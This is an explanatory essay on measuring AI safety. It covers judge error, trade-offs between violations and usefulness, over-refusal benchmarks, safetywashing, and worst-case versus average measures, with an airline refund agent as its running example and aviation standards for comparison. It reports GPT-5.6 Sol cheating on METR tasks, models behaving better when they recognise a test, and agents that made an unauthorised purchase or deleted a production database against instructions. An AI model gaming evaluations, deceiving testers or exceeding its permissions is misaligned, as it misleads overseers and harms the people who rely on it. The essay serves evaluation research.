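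A safer method starts from hand-labelled cases for each system and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta=\text{rate in labelled cases}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate in all cases}-\text{judge's rate in labelled cases})$$

The weight λ is small if the judge is poor. Suppose people find violations in 4% of the labelled cases, the judge flags 6% of those cases and 7% of all cases, and λ is 0.5. The judge's rate is 1 percentage point higher across all cases than in the labelled ones, so the estimate is 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 4.5%. In the biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. The method also may not save much labelling. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%.

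*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range of possible ranks for each agent, instead of a single ranking, if nobody has labelled suitable cases.

Judge errors don't always change the conclusion. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in 32 models, simulated random judge errors 10,000 times. The measured rates moved by at most 1.5 points, and the models stayed in the same broad risk groups. Errors of that size would not reverse the order of Gemini 3 Flash (50.7%) and Llama 3.1 8B (6.3%), but they could reverse the order of GPT-4o (25.2%) and DeepSeek-V3 (24.4%). The simulation used one set of error rates, so it doesn't address a judge that errs more on some models than on others.

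### Changing the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses. Most of Garak's own judges apply fixed rules, such as searching for typical refusal phrases. The researchers used a language model to judge the same responses, which came from three models. Its verdicts differed from those of Garak's judges on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

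A third model checked the responses in the 22 categories to help determine which judge was wrong when the two disagreed. It agreed with the language-model judge 89% of the time and with Garak's own judges 72% of the time, though Garak's judges did better in four categories. In the category with the most disagreement, Garak's judge matched the third model on only 2% of responses, so its success rate was close to 100% minus the rate from the third model's labels. The third model is also imperfect. It matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and those labels came from one of the researchers.

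Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculate this margin by subtracting the judge's agreement with the third model from 100%. This allows for every disagreement in a category to shift the success rate in the same direction, so the margin is better read as an upper limit than as a typical error.

### Violations and usefulness

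An agent that refuses every request never breaks a rule, so a violation rate needs a measure of usefulness next to it. Suppose the airline tests five agents on the same requests:

| Agent | Tasks with a violation | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0% | 0% |
| P | 1% | 60% |
| Q | 1% | 72% |
| R | 3% | 81% |
| S | 4% | 78% |

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Q dominates P, and R dominates S, so the airline can drop P and S without deciding how much a violation matters. It does have to decide that to choose between Q and R, because for every hundred tasks, R completes nine more than Q but has two more violations. Q is the better choice if one violation does more harm than 4.5 completed tasks do good. No agent dominates the Refuser, because the others all have higher violation rates. To exclude it, the airline has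 to set a minimum level of usefulness.

Ray and colleagues proposed a similar rule for Safety Gym. Any method whose final policy satisfies the cost limit ranks above any method whose final policy doesn't. When two methods satisfy the limit after the same amount of training, one dominates if it has a higher final reward or a lower cost rate during training, and is no worse on the other measure. For example, if two methods satisfy a limit of 25, one with a reward of 20 and a cost rate of 0.04 dominates one with a reward of 18 and a cost rate of 0.05. If the second method's cost rate were 0.03, neither would dominate. A third method with a reward of 30 and a final cost of 26 would rank below both because it exceeds the limit.

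Other researchers prefer a single score. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) proposes two, the Safe Goal Count and the Average Safe Goal Rate, each meant to spare researchers from balancing several objectives. A single score makes systems easier to rank, but it has a trade-off between objectives built in. If the airline scored its agents by the share of legitimate tasks completed without a violation, an unapproved refund would lower the score no more than an unanswered question would.

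### Refusing too much

Completion rates combine refusals with ordinary mistakes, so some tests measure excessive refusal directly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* from about 80,000 requests that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, including a harder subset of about 1,000. The excessive refusal rate is the share of the safe requests that a model refuses. The benchmark also has 600 harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the safe ones too.

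The trade-off between preventing harmful answers and refusing safe requests depends on how common each type of request is. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of safe ones that sound dangerous, while model B refuses 90% and 8%. A service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 10,000 are safe but sound dangerous. A answers 50 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 4,000 safe ones, while B answers 100 and wrongly refuses 800. Choosing A therefore prevents 50 harmful answers but adds 3,200 unnecessary refusals, or 64 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be justified if the harmful requests are for instructions on making weapons, but may not be if they are for mild insults.

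Measuring a refusal rate also requires a judge to classify each answer, and many answers are neither full refusals nor full compliance. A model might decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most attack studies equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly question this.

### One model, 11 hours or 270

Violations can also distort scores that aren't meant to measure safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. R&D World gives the resulting estimates:

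| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. It could do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks full-time under the most generous rule. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

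The way cheating runs are scored affects an ordinary success rate far less than a time horizon. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% (50/80) if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is more sensitive because it is the task length at which success falls to 50%, and success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If success drops by five points each time task length doubles, raising the whole curve by 23 points lengthens the time horizon by 4.6 doublings, enough to turn 11.3 hours into more than 270. METR's tasks take people a day at most, so the higher figures also extrapolate well beyond the task lengths tested.

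Each treatment of cheating estimates a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure measures how much acceptable work the model delivers, which is what a customer needs to know. It may understate what the model could do without cheating, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removed much of the evidence on long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Comparing Sol with another model is meaningful only if the testers treated cheating the same way for both, and even then the ranking may depend on which treatment they chose.

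### Do safety scores just track capability?

A newer model often has better safety scores than an older one, but it is usually more capable as well. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed the ranking by capability. For n models without ties, the rank correlation is

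$$r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and r is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Scores on several benchmarks, including tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, correlated strongly with capability. Scores on others, such as tests of bias and of resistance to attack, correlated weakly or not at all. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present progress in capability as progress in safety, and argued for benchmarks that separate the two.

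A safety gain can be useful even when safety correlates strongly with capability. If an agent stops issuing wrong refunds because its arithmetic has improved, customers benefit, but the developer can't credit its safety training. One way to separate the two effects is to compare a model with others of similar capability, as effective robustness does for accuracy. If a developer's new model lowers the violation rate from 8% to 3%, and equally capable models typically have a rate of 4%, only one point of the five-point drop is beyond what capability would predict.

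Later results are mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found better compliance in more capable models, which fits the warning. But the most compliant model in *CRM-Agent-Bench* ranked near the bottom overall, and GPT-6 Astra completed more of AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks than older models did. The older models' lower rates may partly reflect inability rather than restraint, since a weaker model could fail to complete a difficult attack even if it tried.

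The judge can also create a correlation between measured safety and capability. Li found that judges were more likely to accept a failed solution when it came from a more capable coding agent. In a follow-up with eight agent set-ups on the same 250 tasks, the average rank correlation between capability and these false acceptances was 0.94. The study examined whether code worked, not whether agents behaved safely. But if judges also miss more violations by capable agents, perhaps because their work looks more convincing, measured safety would rise with capability even if true safety stayed the same.

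### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to define what they are measuring and to report the judge's performance separately for each system. Fiedler adds that they should state whether they corrected the scores, where the error rates came from and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. For the airline's test of 200 requests, a number that others could compare with their own would come with these details:

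| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version, settings and active safeguards |
| Rule | No refund above $500 without a supervisor's approval |
| Count and exposure | 8 tasks with a violation in 200, including 40 requests above $500 |
| Conditions | Original English wording, no deliberate attacks |
| Attempts | One run per request |
| Judge | A program that compares refund and approval logs, with its error rates on this agent |
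| Correction and uncertainty | Uncorrected; 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, for sampling error only |
| Usefulness | 76% of tasks completed, plus the share of legitimate requests refused |
| Treatment of violations | Tasks with a violation count as failures |

The airline could compare a rival's figure of 2% directly with its own only if their entries matched or if it could recalculate one of the figures. Whether it can recalculate depends on the records. An evaluator who has the result of every attempt and every verdict can convert a per-action rate to a per-task rate or apply a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

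## Should the average case or the worst case decide?

Even when two systems' numbers are fully comparable, one system can be better on average and the other better in the worst case. In the earlier example with ten conditions, system A made fewer errors than system B on average but far more in snow. A buyer couldn't decide between them by measuring more precisely, because the choice depends on how much harm an error does and on who or what determines the conditions.

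Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) want good average performance when no single action can be catastrophic, and consider it important to avoid the worst failures when one can. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs stricter standards of evidence than the rest of the field, because a high average can hide rare but severe failures. In a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), the four about attacks or robustness reported a worst-case or adversarial result, and the six on other subjects did not. One person classified the papers, and the 95% interval for the 40% share runs from 17% to 69%, so this is only a rough indication of what researchers usually report.

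The case for the worst case rests on four premises, each open to a serious objection.

### An opponent may choose the input

Suppose the airline's agent pays an unapproved refund whenever a request contains a certain unusual phrase, which appears in 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. The violation rate among ordinary requests is 0.01%, but a fraudster who knows the phrase gets a refund every time.

A system that is excellent on average can still have such weak points. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which outperform any human but are highly vulnerable to attack. It says that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance. Some attack success rates are now low, as Claude Opus 5's results showed, but they rise with repeated attempts.

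Real attackers rarely know everything, however. A fraudster who doesn't know the phrase and makes 20 independent guesses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, succeeds 0.2% of the time. A worst-case measure would put the risk at 100%. The success rate for the number of attempts an attacker can make is a better estimate of the risk, at least until somebody publishes the phrase and every fraudster can succeed at the first attempt.

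### Some harm can't be undone

Averages work best when people can notice mistakes and correct them. Rabanser and colleagues describe two failures from 2025 that differ in how easily they can be corrected. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without authorisation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's entire production database, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A refund makes up for the purchase, but the company can restore its database only if a copy exists.

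Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average over a long period matters, and that period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within

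$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}\big)$$

where O means "up to a constant factor". If that factor is 1, a decision can cost at most $500, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, the limit for a million decisions is $50 million, or $50 per decision. For 100 million decisions it is $500 million, or $5 per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. If one decision could cost $50 million, the limit for a million decisions would be $5 trillion, which is no reassurance at all.

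Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

The reasoning fails when a single mistake can end the process. An agent with a 0.1% chance per day of an error that closes the business has a 31% chance of closing it within a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵), however well it performs otherwise.

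Almost any useful system has some chance of doing irreversible harm, and so does refusing to act. A medical assistant that answers no questions can't give dangerous advice, but a user with stroke symptoms may lose time as a result. Choosing between acting and refusing therefore still requires comparing the probabilities of these harms.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps. That world could still get worse if people didn't understand what each step did. A good average is therefore reassuring only if the people who calculate it can recognise harm.

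### Rare events become likely at scale

If a service handles 10 million uses a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses has a 63% chance of happening at least once that day. Navaie argues that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but that the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

Scale alone isn't a reason to prefer a worst-case measure, though. The expected number of failures is the average failure rate multiplied by the amount of use, so a large service needs a precise estimate of a very low average. The service's benefits also grow with use.

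The worst case matters more when failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 shops each use an agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each day. If all the agents run the same model and a fault stops them all on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 agents fail at once. A support team that can repair 20 agents a day would easily handle the independent failures but would be overwhelmed by the simultaneous ones.

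### A system may behave well mainly where people test it

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the measured average describes only its behaviour in tests. Navaie argues that appearing to pass a test may even be evidence of deception.

Passing a safety test makes deception more likely only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides unwanted behaviour. If 99% of honest models and 90% of deceptive ones pass the test, a pass lowers that chance to 9.2%. If only 90% of honest models pass because some make ordinary mistakes, while 99% of deceptive ones pass because they are careful, a pass raises it to 10.9%. In both cases, a pass barely changes the evaluator's estimate.

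Searching for the worst case doesn't automatically solve the problem of models recognising tests, because a model may recognise an attack as a test too. OpenAI's replays of real conversations were much harder for a model to identify as tests than OpenAI's conventional tests were. More realistic average-case tests may therefore help more with this problem than harsher tests that look artificial.

### Without limits, every system fails

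An unlimited worst case can't rank one agent above another, because every agent is wrong under some condition. Suppose a fraudster could forge a supervisor's approval so well that the agent couldn't tell it from a real one. An agent that accepted the forgery would pay the fraudster, while an agent that rejected it would also reject real approvals and fail honest customers. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly objects that even brute-force search counts as optimal under pure worst-case assumptions, so researchers have to do some averaging to make progress.

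One reply is to limit the conditions, and another is to require less of the system in every condition. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes the second approach, using an idea from Christiano. The model must always behave acceptably, but it needs to earn a high reward only on average. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting. The requirement should also be easy enough to meet that it doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

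For the airline, the rule could be that the agent never pays more than $500 without an entry in the approval log. The agent can obey this rule even if the entry is forged. The airline can measure completed tasks separately, as an average. The payment software can also enforce the rule outside the model, with a few lines of code that engineers can check far more thoroughly than a language model. This works only for harms that someone has expressed as a rule.

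### Nobody can measure the true maximum

Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is comprehensively safe, because the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Testers can calculate a margin of error for an average over a stated distribution, but nobody can calculate how much worse the next attack might be.

The average mostly loses this advantage when failures are very rare. If one phrase in a million makes the agent break a rule, 3,000 random tests have only a 0.3% chance of including it. A directed search may be much more likely to find it, and a single confirmed failure proves that the worst case is bad.

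A maximum also doesn't measure how often a system fails. Wang and colleagues, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where equipment in different hospitals adds different random noise. One network withstands every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but is often wrong under random noise on the rest. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstands every allowed perturbation on far fewer scans. If "often" means half the time, the first network would get the better adversarial score even though it makes errors on 10% of noisy scans and the second on only 5%.

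The conclusion depends on how often noise fools the first network on the difficult scans. If that happened less than a quarter of the time, the first network would make fewer errors under random noise as well.

### Does resistance to attack cost accuracy?

Robey and colleagues describe it as well known that training against attacks lowers ordinary performance. In their CIFAR-10 results, such training cost 9.6 points of clean accuracy and added 48.7 points under attack. If all errors matter equally, the attack-trained model labels more photos correctly only when attackers have altered more than about one photo in six:

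$$\frac{9.6}{9.6+48.7}\approx 16\%$$

A company that sorts holiday photos would probably prefer the standard model. A company that screens images for banned content might choose the more robust model, either because it faces enough attacks or because it considers a missed attack much worse than an ordinary error.

Average-case accuracy and worst-case accuracy can conflict. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs. The animal's outline gives the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker limited to small changes can't alter it. Thousands of faint details together give the right answer 99% of the time, but the attacker can change them to indicate the other animal. A model that uses only the outline has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. To reach 99%, a model has to follow the details when they disagree with the outline. The attacker can create that disagreement in almost any photo,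 so the model's accuracy under attack falls to nearly zero.

Real photos may not involve this conflict. The usual limit lets each colour value change by at most 8, so two photos that differ by more than 16 in at least one colour value cannot be altered to match. Photos of a cat and a dog normally differ by far more than that. If every two photos of different objects differ by more than 16 in at least one colour value, some rule would label every photo and every altered version correctly.

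Such a rule can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a model reached 97% accuracy under attack on its training photos but only 47% on new ones. The model could meet both demands on photos it had seen, so the difficulty in that experiment was generalizing to new ones. Robey and colleagues cite proofs that, for some families of models, a limited number of examples is enough to learn good average accuracy but not good robust accuracy.

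The evidence therefore shows a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness for the training methods tested on images. It doesn't establish that every accurate image classifier must be fragile, and it has little bearing on safeguards outside a model, such as a payment limit.

### Artificial limits and real attackers

The usual test sets may also contain attacks that few people would attempt. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They also question why an error caused by a slightly altered input should be a different security problem from any other error an attacker can cause.

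For example, suppose the airline's agent accepts photos of damaged luggage as evidence for a claim. A test could allow tiny changes to every colour value, which a fraudster might have neither the skill nor any reason to make. It would leave out photos of somebody else's broken suitcase, although submitting one is a much easier fraud. Robust accuracy could therefore be too pessimistic an estimate of how the agent would perform against the fraudsters the airline faces, and still not account for their most likely method.

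This criticism applies less to recent tests of agents, which often start from something an attacker would want, such as a customer's address. The small-change tests are still useful in research because they let people compare defences under identical rules, but a buyer needs a test based on what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Average performance and average harm

Much of the case against averages concerns averages of performance, in which every failure counts the same. An average of harm gives more weight to severe failures. Suppose system A does 1 unit of harm in 1% of uses, while system B does 5,000 units in one use in 100,000:

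| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate per use | 1% | 0.001% |
| Harm per violation | 1 unit | 5,000 units |
| Expected harm per use | 0.01 units | 0.05 units |
| Expected violations in 10 million uses | 100,000 | 100 |
| Expected harm in 10 million uses | 100,000 units | 500,000 units |

B's violation rate is a thousand times lower than A's, but its expected harm is five times higher. If these figures are right and the harms can be added together, A is safer on average, and we can see this without a worst-case measure.

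A severity scale with a narrow range would hide this. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1. A would score 0.9975 and B 0.99999, so B would look safer.

Testing could easily give the wrong answer too. In 3,000 tests, A would have about 30 violations, while B would have a 97% chance of having none. If B had none, its measured harm would be zero, compared with about 0.01 units per use for A.

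Even if the tester knows B's violation rate, the harm from each violation may be uncertain. B's expected harm is greater than A's if each B violation does more than 1,000 units of harm. If experts can say only that the figure is between 500 and 50,000, B's expected harm is between half of A's and fifty times A's.

The problem gets worse when severity has no known limit. Suppose a system does 1 unit of harm in one use in 100, 10 units in one in 1,000, and so on, with severity rising tenfold each time frequency falls tenfold. Every level adds 0.01 units to the expected harm. The eight levels down to one use in a billion add up to 0.08, but 3,000 tests would probably show only the first two, which add up to 0.02. If severity rose twentyfold at each level, the eight levels would add up to 2.55 units, 85 times the total for the first two. If the levels continued forever, the expected harm would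 be infinite in both cases. Navaie therefore argues that when losses have a long tail, evaluators should study that tail.

Very different outcomes can also have the same average. A thousand losses of $5,000 and one loss of $5 million have the same total. A company that can absorb $5,000 at a time may not survive losing $5 million at once, so it could reasonably pay to avoid the large loss even when the expected costs are equal.

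### How aircraft designers combine the two

Aviation regulators sort possible failures by their worst consequences and then limit how often each kind may occur. Under the European guidance for large aircraft, as summarised by the training company Sassofia (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. Navaie cites the American guidance for the same figure and calls it a target for the safety argument rather than a measured achievement.

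The limit applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic. The objective for all systems on an aircraft is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that allowance:

$$\frac{10^{-7}\text{ per hour}}{100}=10^{-9}\text{ per hour}$$

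Sassofia explains that such a failure should not be expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. If those aircraft fly 50 million hours in total, a condition at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring. With 100 conditions at the limit, the expected number of accidents is five. Even this very strict standard allows a small average rate of failure.

Aircraft designers also have to meet a worst-case rule. The US aviation regulator's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says that no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. The European guidance requires designers to assume such a failure "regardless of its probability". The 1988 guidance lets designers exclude a combination of failures only if it is extremely improbable, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose two independent controls each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same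 hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But if 1% of one control's failures have a cause that disables both, the rate of joint failure is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Two copies of one AI model would be poor backups for each other because the same cause could make both fail.

Some failures don't suit a probability limit. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance and keeps the single-failure rule, makes an exception for some emergency escape equipment. So many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine its probability, so the regulator accepts required design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. For certain brake failures, a separate rule lets the aircraft's stopping distance no more than double, which caps the severity without requiring an estimate of the frequency. *Worst-Case Distributed Systems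 Design* gives a similar reason for caution in computer networks. Software often can't tell a delayed message from a failed machine, so designers do well to assume the worst, although this can reduce ordinary performance.

Industrial safety standards also use very low failure rates, but the limit depends on whether failures are counted per demand or per hour. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4, the strictest level for industrial safety systems, as a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, without giving a unit. IEC 61508, the standard that defines the level, sets a separate range for each unit. A system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. A system that works continuously may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

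Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers lack base rates, a complete list of failure modes and systems that stay the same over time. Direct testing couldn't establish such a low rate either, because by the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system. Aircraft designers can calculate much of the risk from the known failure rates of parts, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. Navaie still thinks AI should follow aviation in requiring stronger evidence for claims about more severe and less reversible harm. Single-failure rules and caps on severity also carry over to AI, since neither depends on knowing a rate.

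### Which measure suits which use

The table applies these considerations to particular uses. "Known conditions" means the evaluator has reliable records of what the system will face and how often. Where the conditions are only roughly known, CVaR allows for some error in the assumed mix, and probabilistic robustness tolerates a stated fraction of failures.

| Use | Opponent | Can people undo the harm? | Scale | Known conditions? | Main measure |
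|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting adverts that staff check | None | Yes | Small | Yes | Average performance |
| Changing flight bookings | Few | Mostly, at a cost | Millions of uses | Yes | Average harm per use, with results for each customer group |
| Estimating readings from factory sensors | None | Usually | One site | Roughly | CVaR or probabilistic robustness |
| Paying refunds | Fraudsters | Partly | Millions of uses | Not for fraud | Attack success within affordable attempts, multiplied by the loss, with a cap on each payment |
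| Driving on public roads | Rarely | Not injuries or deaths | Millions of miles | Mostly | A separate rate limit for each level of severity |
| Editing the only copy of a database | Possibly | No | Any | No | A block on deletion outside the model, tested under the worst conditions found |
| Refusing help with weapons | Determined attackers | No | Millions of uses | No | The worst result found by adaptive attackers, with limits on access and no claim of safety from a clean test |
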